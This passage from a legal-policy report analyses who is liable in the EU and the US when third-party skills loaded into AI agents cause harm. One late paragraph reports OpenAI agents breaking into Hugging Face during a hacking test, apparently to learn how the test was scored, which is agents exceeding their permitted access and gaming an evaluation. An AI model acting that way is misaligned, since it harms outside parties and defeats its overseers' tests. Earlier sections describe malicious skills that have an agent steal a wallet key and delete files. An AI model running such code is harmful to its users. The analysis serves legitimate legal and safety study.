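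The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction has fixed this. A paid skill first published in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless its publisher later modifies it substantially.

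### Which member states have enacted it

Because the EU's product liability law is a directive, a victim sues under the national law that implements it. Hungary was the first to finish implementing it, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. When Reed Smith counted late that summer, twelve other states had draft legislation and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

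Germany has since enacted its law. According to Januschewsky, parliament passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

In a country that misses the deadline for adopting the Directive into national law, a victim can't sue a company directly under the Directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, but they can't always read a statute written for physical goods as covering an app. The victim could also seek compensation from the state for the delay, but that would be a slow process.

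### What the victim must prove

Only a natural person can claim under the Directive, so a business cannot use it to recover its losses if a skill empties its accounts. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the Directive covers, and that the defect caused that damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the other products people will foreseeably use with it, and any ability it has to acquire new features. All three matter for an agent that loads skills. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a company that sells an agent could not rely on a notice telling users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

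The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the victim uses only for work and data that the victim uses even partly for work. Victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage.

Proving a defect in an AI product can be difficult, since the evidence is usually on the company's servers. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin in December 2027, a breach of its security requirements could therefore help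 a victim win.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule, although the Directive may not allow this. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

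Some of a manufacturer's defences are weak for software. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. A publisher that releases a harmless skill and adds harmful code a month later therefore can't use this defence. A manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, except in countries such as Finland that exclude this defence. An agent company would struggle to argue this about malicious skills, which have been public knowledge since February 2026.

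Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a manufacturer that is liable under the Directive cannot use a disclaimer or any other contract term to limit what it owes an injured person.

### Free software and the companies that build on it

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The test for commercial activity is similar to the Cyber Resilience Act's test for placing a product on the market, including in how it treats prices and personal data. Supply by a non-profit generally isn't commercial, so the OpenClaw Foundation should be outside the Directive.

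The exemption does not apply to products that a business gives away for commercial reasons. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and builds software, would not expect it to protect a free tool on a company's website.

If a company builds free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. The German company that sells accountants a desktop assistant built on OpenClaw would have to pay if a flaw in OpenClaw made the assistant delete an accountant's holiday videos, and the Directive would give the company no claim against the Foundation. If the same flaw deleted clients' tax files, the accountant would have no claim under the Directive, because those files are used for professional purposes.

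A company that uses a software component sold by a small firm may agree in advance not to recover its losses from that firm. An injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

### Is a skill "mere source code"?

Recital 13 of the Directive includes software but appears to exclude much of it. It lists operating systems, applications and AI systems as software, which can cause damage "through its execution". But it states that information is not a product, and that liability should not extend to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". In its slides, BVMed (2026), a German trade association for medical technology, interprets the German bill as containing the same exclusion.

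Taken literally, this would exclude a skill's Python script, because the user receives and runs it as source code. Many ordinary programs work the same way, so the literal reading would defeat much of the purpose of including software. It would also conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act, which treats source code as software.

The word "mere" suggests a better reading, in which source code is excluded only if it does no more than inform its reader, as code in a textbook does. The publisher of a skill includes a script so that an agent can run it, so on this reading the script is software and can be a product. The explanatory notes in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) point out that neither the Directive nor the German bill defines software, which leaves both open to future technical developments. Courts therefore have room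 to adopt this reading.

It is less clear whether text-only skills count as products. The Directive, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, does not require software to consist of computer code. It also covers digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, because they control machines. However, lawmakers added this rule because digital files as such are not products, and it is limited to files for making physical objects, so it does not cover a skill that manages an inbox.

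Case law also supports excluding them. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Recital 13 excludes information in broad terms, so a court that excludes an e-book would probably also exclude a skill that consists only of English instructions. A victim would have a good argument that *Krone* is different, because the newspaper's reader could think about the advice before acting on it, while an agent may act on a skill before its user has read any of it. If the court rejected that argument, the victim would have to base the claim on the agent.

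### From the manufacturer to the distributor

A claimant would first sue the manufacturer, meaning whoever developed the product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it.

A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed someone else to supply, and the component's maker can be liable alongside it. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so a text-only skill might count as part of an agent even if it isn't a product in its own right. The company that sells the agent could then have to pay for harm caused by a skill that a stranger wrote.

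Whether a company is liable for a defective skill that someone else supplied depends on whether it consented to the skill. Under recital 18 of the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component. It does consent if it authorises someone else to supply the component or presents the component as part of its product. For example, if a television is advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website, the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app.

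OpenAI approves each plugin before listing it in the directory for its own agents, which looks much more like authorising the plugin than merely making its use technically possible. A company whose agent accepts any folder the user downloads has a better defence. This gives companies a reason not to review skills, but a limited one, because an agent that runs unreviewed skills with access to everything is more likely to be defective itself. Its manufacturer is liable for that defect even without having consented to any particular skill.

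If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer that places the product on the EU market and the manufacturer's authorised representative, an EU-based person or company with a written mandate. Both are easier to reach than the manufacturer, but a seller who uploads a skill from abroad may have neither. The representative that a foreign marketplace appoints under the Digital Services Act has a different role, which does not make it liable for skills. If there is no importer or authorised representative, a fulfilment service provider can be liable, but the definition of that term refers to warehousing and packaging and hardly fits a download.

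The victim can demand the full amount from any party liable for the same damage, and the liable parties can then settle their shares among themselves. Distributors are liable only as a fallback. If the victim can't identify a liable party in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor it got the product from. If the distributor doesn't do so within one month, it must pay as if it were the manufacturer.

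A website that sells skills could not avoid liability just by naming a seller in Singapore. If it gets its skills directly from sellers outside the EU, it also has no earlier distributor to name, so it could be liable for many of the skills it sells.

### When a platform looks like the supplier

Many marketplaces will argue that they aren't distributors because they only bring buyers and sellers together. Article 8(4) can still make such a platform liable if it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders, looks like the supplier, and fails to name a liable party within a month. A platform that is clearly only an intermediary does not become liable just because it cannot name the seller.

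The first condition is the average-consumer test in Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, which also decides when a platform loses its host exemption for consumer protection claims. The test is met if the way the platform presents the product or handles the transaction would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or a trader under its authority or control, supplied the product. Small print about the platform's role may therefore not help the platform. Recital 24 of the Act gives examples, including a platform that sells under its own name and one that doesn't clearly show who the trader is.

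Both conditions are easier for a victim to meet when the seller is anonymous. If a skill's page shows only a nickname and the receipt comes from the platform, a buyer could reasonably think that the platform sold it. The platform may also be unable to name the seller a month after the harm. Small platforms are exempt from the Digital Services Act's duty to check traders' identities, but not from this liability, so they may want to check anyway.

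An agent makes the platform's role even less clear. Suppose a user asks a company's agent for a budgeting tool, and the agent replies that it has bought and installed one from the company's marketplace. The user never sees the publisher's name and would naturally assume the company supplied the tool. The company could avoid this by having the agent name the seller and ask for approval before buying.

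### A claim for a stolen wallet and deleted photographs

Suppose Clara, a teacher in Munich, pays €15 in January 2027 for a skill that sorts photographs. The seller is anonymous and uses a small website that takes a commission. Clara adds the skill to a desktop agent she bought from a large AI company. The skill's script copies her cryptocurrency wallet's key, and a thief uses it to take coins worth €5,000. The script then deletes a folder of family photographs. Clara has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €900 to restore them.

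The loss of the photographs counts as damage because they are private data and the skill destroyed them. The German bill lets a victim claim the cost of restoring data instead of waiting for the manufacturer to restore it. The Directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, and Germany's Civil Code generally allows it only for harm to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. If the firm had failed, Clara might have received very little.

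The stolen coins probably don't count as property damage. The Directive covers damage to property or its destruction, but the coins still exist in the thief's wallet. The script copied the key without destroying or corrupting it, and recital 20 distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. Under recital 24, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Clara could argue that losing coins forever is no different from having them destroyed, and the Directive does refer to "any property". But her argument would be especially difficult in Germany, where the bill refers to damage to a "Sache", which in the Civil Code means a physical object.

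The result would be different if a skill erased the only copy of the key. That would be destruction of data, and the victim can claim all resulting material losses, which should include the value of the coins that nobody can access any more. A skill that deletes a wallet file by mistake could therefore lead to more compensation than one used to steal the coins.

| Clara's loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
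|---|---|---|
| Family photographs without a backup | Yes | Private data destroyed |
| Family photographs with a free backup | No | No material loss |
| Photographs she also uses for teaching | No | Data used partly for work |
| Stolen coins | Probably not | Coins moved, not damaged or destroyed |
| Coins lost because the skill erased the only key | Probably yes | Material loss from destroyed data |
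| Leaked private messages | No | Data protection law applies instead |
| The €15 price | No | The defective product itself |

The defect is easy to prove, because users do not expect a photo organiser to delete their photographs. The thief's crime does not break the chain of causation, and under Article 13 a defendant's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. Clara must still show that the product for which the defendant is responsible was defective. Her own carelessness can reduce the award, for example if she ignored a security update that would have stopped the script.

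The anonymous seller is the manufacturer but can't be found, and no importer or representative is known, so Clara writes to the website's operator on 1 March. The operator has only the seller's email address and payment account number, so it cannot name anyone by 1 April. If a court considers the operator a distributor, it must pay the €900. If it is only a platform, it must pay if Clara reasonably thought she was buying from it, which is likely if the website's page named no seller.

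Clara can also sue the AI company. It did not approve this skill, which came from another website, so she would have to prove that the agent itself was defective. If the agent let a new skill delete a folder without asking her, that would be strong evidence of a defect. The company might reply that the agent did ask and Clara clicked "yes". The company's logs should show whether this happened.

Under the Directive, Clara can recover at most €900 of the €5,915 she lost. Few people would sue a large company over €900. If the same skill harmed hundreds of people, EU law already allows a consumer organisation to bring a representative action for them.

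### What fault-based law adds

The Directive leaves other national claims intact, so Clara can still seek the €5,000 from anyone whose fault caused the loss. The thief would owe it. She would have to prove negligence to recover it from the website or the AI company, and the website could also rely on the host exemption.

National differences matter more here. Germany's main negligence rule protects health, property and similar rights, but generally not purely financial interests. It is unsettled whether cryptocurrency counts as a protected right. French law has no such general restriction, so a victim in France would have a better chance against a careless marketplace. Denmark proposes to keep its own rule for distributors, according to Reed Smith. Under that rule, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor must prove that it did not make the product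 dangerous.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

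The withdrawal probably makes little difference to Clara. Her agent isn't a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for her to prove the causal link, and she would still have had to prove the company's fault. She may also get the agent's logs through her claim for the photographs, and could perhaps use them to support her claim for the coins. A victim who lost only coins could not get the logs this way.

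### The five cases under product liability

The Directive does not cover the hobbyist in case A, even if the skill includes a script, because they supply it for free and outside any business. They could still be liable for negligence under national law. Under German law, a donor is liable only for intent or gross negligence, and a court could apply the same standard to a free skill.

The company in case B is a manufacturer even though its skill is free. Replacing the skill's scripts with English instructions would help it less under the Directive than under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Directive covers software supplied as an online service. If a fault in the company's online service deleted a consumer's private files, the company could be liable whatever the skill contained. However, a social media tool mostly serves businesses, and the Directive does not protect their professional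 data.

The anonymous seller in case C is strictly liable for the script that harmed Clara. If the seller had offered the same script for free under an open licence, the Directive might not have applied, because it is unclear whether publishing malware to steal is a "commercial activity". If it did not apply, the seller would still be liable under ordinary law, but Clara would lose her strict liability claim against the website.

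The non-profit in case D is neither a distributor nor a platform for consumer sales as long as its registry stays free and non-commercial. If a skill from the registry deletes a user's photographs, the user can bring a strict liability claim only against a commercial publisher of the skill or a company that sold the agent. A user who runs a hobbyist's skill on the free version of OpenClaw therefore has nobody to sue under the Directive.

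The AI company in case E has the greatest potential liability, because it is the manufacturer of its agent and is probably also liable for defective skills that it approved for that agent.

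## The American debate on liability for insecure software

No American statute holds software companies liable for defective products as the EU's new directive does. State courts decide most claims for injury and loss under judge-made law, and people harmed by insecure software have rarely recovered anything. Since 2023, reformers have proposed federal rules that would hold companies liable but mostly exempt volunteers. That approach is hard to apply when users install software directly from a volunteer, as they do with many agent skills.

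### Why software makers rarely pay

Most software comes with terms that disclaim liability for harm. The MIT licence, one of the most popular open-source licences, provides code "as is" and excludes its developers' liability for any claim. ClawHub's MIT-0 licence keeps this disclaimer. Hansen Partnership's blog explains that developers use such clauses to warn users that free code comes with no obligation to fix it. Paid software usually has a similar disclaimer, although its buyers have more reason to expect it to work.

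Under American law, most sales of goods carry an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. In Pell and Dempsey's interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024), the lawyer Jim Dempsey explains that this promise rarely helps software users, because sellers can cancel it with words such as "as is" and because it covers sales of goods, whereas companies license most software. Massachusetts forbids such disclaimers for consumer goods, but a software user there would still need a court to decide that the software was a good.

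Manufacturers of physical products once relied on the same disclaimers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that courts threw them out as strict liability spread, but left them in place for software.

A disclaimer binds only people who accepted it, but an agent can also harm people who didn't. For example, a carelessly written skill might make an accountant's agent send a client's tax file to a stranger. The client could sue the skill's publisher for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, a person usually can't recover a financial loss in negligence unless it came with physical injury or property damage. *Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) calls this rule a major obstacle for victims of flawed code. Some courts have relaxed it for data breaches, according to *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025).

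Strict liability would be easier for the victim, but it applies only to products. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

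### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

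The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it, such as what its characters said. Garcia's complaints about the design included that the app did not check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court drew on an earlier Florida case in which a crash victim blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver.

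Garcia's negligence claim also survived. The court reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it, so they had a duty to reduce the risk or protect people from it.

This was an early decision by one trial court, which had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend, because courts had already begun to examine the design of social media in this way. However, a California state judge had found Facebook more like a service than a product. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, brought similar design claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2025.

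The distinction between design and expression would help someone suing the company that made an agent. The company decides whether its agent runs a new skill's commands without asking, and a court could assess that decision much as it would assess the lack of an age check. The distinction is harder to apply to a text-only skill. Its publisher would compare it to the mushroom encyclopedia, and the victim would compare it to the chart. The victim's comparison is better, because people install a skill to make a machine do something rather than to read it, but no reported ruling cited here settles the point.

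### The 2023 strategy

In March 2023 the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* called for a law that would make companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions to secure their software. The law would stop powerful companies from disclaiming all liability by contract. It would also include a safe harbour, protecting companies from liability if they followed a recognised standard for developing and maintaining software securely.

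The strategy placed responsibility on whoever could best prevent harm. The Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* recounts that this excluded end users and the open-source developers of components in commercial products. The exclusion clearly protects a volunteer whose library is used in a paid app, but it might not protect the maintainer of OpenClaw, because OpenClaw is a complete program that people install themselves.

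The best objection to the safe harbour, made in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, is that it does little for developers who must go to court to prove that they qualify. As with Section 230, the legal costs would fall hardest on small organisations. The R Street Institute's *Software liability* adds that vague rules would attract opportunistic lawsuits against careful and careless companies alike.

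A few states already have a related safe harbour. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act shields businesses from lawsuits over data breaches, relying mainly on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, according to *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025). The Act protects businesses that hold data, so it doesn't specify how secure a software maker's product has to be.

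### Dempsey's minimum standard

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey tries to make liability predictable. His proposal starts with a list of well-known mistakes that would make a developer liable almost automatically, such as a default password or a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would draw the list from a catalogue of 934 common weaknesses kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, choosing the entries that were definite enough to enforce.

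For flaws not on the list, courts would ask whether the developer had rejected a reasonable, safer design and so left the product unreasonably dangerous. But developers would not be liable for hard-to-detect flaws if they had followed a demanding process, such as running automated tests and tracking the origin of every component. In every case, a victim could sue only if somebody had exploited the flaw and caused actual damage.

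If the company in case B publishes a skill with an administrator password written into its script and a thief uses the password, the company is liable under the list. If the skill can delete a customer's posts without asking, a court would consider how easily the company could have added a confirmation step. If thorough testing misses an obscure flaw in a third-party library, the safe harbour applies. If the skill has no coding mistake but has more access than it needs, the victim would need to prove that narrower access was a reasonable alternative.

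In the interview, Dempsey mainly has lawsuits between businesses in mind and sets out no separate rule for volunteers. The Record lists open source among the issues a federal liability law would still have to settle. Without an exemption, a hobbyist who left a default password in a free tool could face the same near-automatic liability as a large company.

The weakest part of the proposal is its safe harbour, because nobody has yet written a suitable process standard. Dempsey himself criticises NIST's secure development framework for letting developers define their own risks and choose how to address them. A company could understate its risks, complete every step and still release insecure software. Choi similarly warns in *Tainted Source Code* that security standards often become a paperwork exercise.

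### A shield, a sword and a cap

Bambauer and Teplinsky would keep a general duty of reasonable care and add a list of worst practices and a list of best practices. Developers who used a listed worst practice would be automatically liable. Those who followed a listed best practice would be immune, but only for the part of the software it concerned. For example, a publisher who encrypted users' keys properly would be protected against a claim about encryption, but not against one about a missing confirmation step.

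CISA would update both lists every year and could add newly discovered dangers in an emergency. Developers would normally have three years to remove the worst practices from old code, but immunity would be available immediately. At first, they could either certify their own compliance or pay for an outside audit.

Bambauer and Teplinsky, unlike Dempsey, say what should happen to volunteers. They propose subsidies or tax credits for the cost of compliance, and a cap on damages for small businesses and open-source groups, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure. A cap addresses what happens after a court finds a developer liable, a problem that Musser (2025) finds neglected. One mistake in a popular free program could harm thousands of people, and without a cap its maintainer could owe damages to all of them.

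They worry most that developers would have little reason to do more than the shield requires. They would respond by setting demanding requirements and paying for extra precautions. If the cap were a multiple of revenue, a hobbyist with no revenue would owe nothing, and a small team could expose millions of users to harm while paying very little. This may be acceptable as a way to keep volunteers, but the victims would bear the losses.

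### Charging the companies that use free code

Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, starts from Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a free logging library maintained by volunteers and used by companies around the world. She argues that companies benefit from free code without paying for its upkeep, which leaves too few people to keep it secure. Sharma thinks the law should hold liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, usually the company that builds free code into a product. The company knows which components it uses and can check them before release. Fixing a vulnerable component during development costs about 1% as much as replacing it after release.

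Sharma compares such companies to carmakers, which are responsible for faulty parts they buy from suppliers. She proposes that Congress set mandatory security standards, particularly for critical infrastructure, that apply only to those who profit from open-source software. She would exempt volunteers because new burdens would drive them away and leave the code even less secure. Companies that complied in good faith could get a safe harbour from liability for some attacks, such as those by foreign states. She also suggests protecting people and companies from liability for flaws in projects they had contributed to diligently.

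Most scholars share her view of volunteers. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a literature survey, found relative consensus on open-source developers. Choi reports that none of the articles the survey reviewed supported making them liable.

Choi disagrees with the consensus. He argues that a maintainer often understands a component better than the company using it does, and that American law doesn't excuse other donors merely because they gave something away. People who donate food or blood can be liable if they are careless enough. Choi would apply a similar standard to code, requiring a victim to prove either gross negligence or a clear departure from professional practice.

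The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, supports part of his argument. Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. From 2021, someone using the name JiaT75 spent two years gaining his trust, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. He handed it over in 2023, and a year later JiaT75 released an update with a hidden backdoor. Another volunteer noticed it by luck before it spread widely. Companies using the tool had little chance of finding it, which counts against leaving every check to them. But liability wouldn't have helped much either. An impostor had deceived Collin, so a court would probably not find him grossly negligent, and nobody has identified JiaT75.

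Choi's better idea is to give sites that host code their own duty of care, which could include verifying identities, scanning for flaws and warning users about abandoned projects. The duty could vary with a site's size and resources. This suits skill registries well because one operator can check thousands of publishers with less effort than users can. However, Section 230 would probably block many claims based on this duty unless Congress changed it.

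Sharma's approach has the same gap as the Cyber Resilience Act, because there is no company to charge when a user downloads OpenClaw directly and adds a hobbyist's skill.

### What made Amazon a seller

Courts have considered whether a marketplace is liable for a third party's product, mainly in cases about Amazon. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar from an outside vendor broke, and the leash recoiled and permanently blinded Heather Oberdorf in one eye. Nobody could find the vendor. The Third Circuit held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law, reasoning that it was the only party she could still sue, had the power to remove dangerous products, and could spread the cost of injuries through its fees. The full court later set that ruling aside to reconsider the case, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court could answer the question.

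In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery caught fire and badly burned its buyer. Amazon had stored the battery, shipped it in an Amazon box and taken the payment. The California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had placed itself between the seller and the buyer. California courts reached the same result in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) for a hoverboard that caught fire, although the seller had shipped it directly to the buyer. Amazon still controlled the payment and the communication between the two, and took a fee.

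Other courts disagreed. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held that Amazon was not a seller under Maryland law because it had never owned the headlamp that started a fire. The Supreme Court of Texas reasoned similarly in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), in which a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. In *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020), about a teenager who died after taking caffeine powder, Ohio's Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a supplier under the state's product liability statute.

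| Case | State law | Who shipped the product | Could Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberdorf | Pennsylvania | Outside seller | Yes, but the full court set the ruling aside |
| Bolger | California | Amazon | Yes |
| Loomis | California | Outside seller | Yes |
| Erie Insurance | Maryland | Amazon | No |
| McMillan | Texas | Amazon | No |
| Stiner | Ohio | Outside seller | No |

Whether Amazon handled the product therefore does not explain why the courts split. Courts that ruled for Amazon mostly looked for a formal role, such as owning the goods, while those that ruled against it asked whether Amazon controlled the sale and could make it safer.

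### Paid and free skills

A skill marketplace ships nothing, so the reasoning in *Loomis* matters most. Suppose a Californian buys a skill from the anonymous seller in case C, through a website that takes the payment and a commission. The buyer can't find the seller, and the website controls the sale, as Amazon did in *Loomis*. In Texas the buyer would probably lose, because the website never owned the skill and merely passes on a licence to it.

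Even in California, the buyer would have to show that the skill was a product and that it caused a kind of harm strict liability covers. The Amazon plaintiffs had burns and other physical injuries, but a stolen wallet looks more like a financial loss, which is usually not covered. Section 230 may also be an obstacle, although the courts in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* held that it did not protect Amazon's own part in a sale.

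A free skill can still lead to strict liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends this liability to businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. The company in case B does this when it offers a free skill for its paid service. The AI company in case E arguably does it too, since its directory makes its agent more attractive and the company controls what gets listed.

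The non-profit in case D can also remove dangerous skills, and may be the only party a victim can find. But a court is unlikely to treat it as a seller, because it takes no payment and cannot spread the cost of injuries through prices. It could still face a negligence claim.

The hobbyist in case A isn't a commercial seller and could be liable only for carelessness. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 wouldn't help a hobbyist who publishes alone, because it covers only individuals who volunteer for a non-profit or a government body. It may protect a volunteer who reviews code for the OpenClaw Foundation from a claim of ordinary negligence, but it doesn't protect the Foundation itself.

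### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed the liability law that the 2023 strategy called for, and the government has since retreated from related measures. The Biden administration had required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure practices. Choi notes that an executive order in June 2025 removed plans for stronger attestations. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget ended the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide whether to require attestations.

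The Federal Trade Commission can still act against businesses with poor security. It has brought few such cases, and Choi points out that its focus on businesses leaves out most open-source projects.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. It would also limit developers' use of contract terms to escape liability. The Act would settle whether agents are products, a question *Garcia* answered only in part, but it is less clear whether a skill would count as an AI system. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends.

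The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The liability rule would help people who never accepted an AI company's terms. But it targets companies that build advanced models, so it would do little about a carelessly written skill from a hobbyist.

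### California's suit against OpenAI

A case in California could test this kind of liability before Congress acts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that this made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

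If California wins, the case could establish that a developer is responsible for harm its agents cause to outsiders, even if no employee ordered it. OpenAI could not rely on a user's acceptance of its terms, because its own test harmed another company. But a trial court's ruling would not bind other courts, and a settlement might leave the question undecided.

The result would probably offer little guidance on free frameworks. OpenAI ran the agents itself and could have contained or stopped them, so it had the kind of control that the *Garcia* court based its duty of care on. The OpenClaw Foundation doesn't run the agents that people install on their own computers. If one of those agents attacked a website after loading a stranger's skill, a court would still have to decide how much responsibility fell on the user, the skill's publisher and the framework's maintainer.

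## What should make duties rise

After a skill causes harm, a court can look at who did what and divide the blame. Legislators who write duties in advance don't have that information, so they need a simpler measure of who should do more. The candidates are legal form, revenue, staff, reach, control over the code, and the access a skill gets on the user's machine.

The table shows how heavy the duties would be in each of the five cases if a single measure determined them. It assumes that the skills in cases A to C have few users, that the company in case B is small, that the seller's skill in case C can read passwords, and that the registry in case D has 40 million users.

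| Measure | A: hobbyist | B: company with a free skill | C: anonymous seller | D: non-profit registry | E: AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Light | Heavy | Light, if an individual | Heavy | Heavy |
| Revenue | Light | Light | Light | Light | Heavy |
| Staff | Light | Light | Light | Light | Heavy |
| Reach | Light | Light | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Control over the code | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Light | Heavy |
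| Access | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Varies by skill | Varies by skill |

Some of these results are plainly wrong. If duties depended on revenue and staff, a registry with 40 million users would have the same duties as a hobbyist, and if they depended on control over the code, the hobbyist would have heavier duties than the registry.

### Legal form, revenue and staff

Duties could depend on legal form, which separates organisations from individuals. The Cyber Resilience Act uses this test for stewards, who must be legal persons. Its advantage is that an authority can find a registered organisation and send it an order. But a maintainer can avoid a steward's duties by never setting up a foundation, and the test treats hobbyists and anonymous thieves alike.

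Duties under the Act also depend on whether anyone monetises the software, and many people are unsure what their duties are. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey in which 54% of respondents who knew of the Act were unclear about the difference between a manufacturer and a steward. Among non-commercial contributors, 61% were unsure whether the Act applied to them. The survey closed before the European Commission published its draft guidance in March, so fewer people may be unsure now.

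The newest American laws on advanced AI base duties on a developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold to define large developers and counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself up.

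Only the AI company in case E could cross this threshold, and it would do so because it develops a frontier model, not because it runs a marketplace. The non-profit in case D would stay below it however many people used its registry. The threshold is also abrupt, since a developer with $490 million in revenue avoids duties that apply in full to one with $510 million. Revenue is a good guide to what a company can afford, but not to how many people a free service could harm.

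The number of staff has the same weakness. The Digital Services Act exempts most platforms with fewer than 50 staff from its middle tiers, provided they also meet a financial limit. But a project can grow without hiring if other companies lend it engineers, as Tencent does for OpenClaw, and those engineers may not count as its staff. ClawHub also uses a language model to review skills, so its staff count is becoming a worse measure of the size of its operation.

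### Reach

Reach is the number of people who use a service or a skill. The Digital Services Act's top tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a small registry's duties hardly grow until it has that many users.

Duties can also rise with the reach of an individual listing. In *Principles for Package Repository Security*, Cable and Steindler (2024) set out voluntary standards for package repositories, the sites from which programmers download reusable code. They ask repositories to require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for critical packages, for example the top 1% by downloads. On ClawHub, that would have been about 650 of the 65,175 skills listed in June. A rule for the top 10% would have covered about 6,500 skills and nearly half of all downloads.

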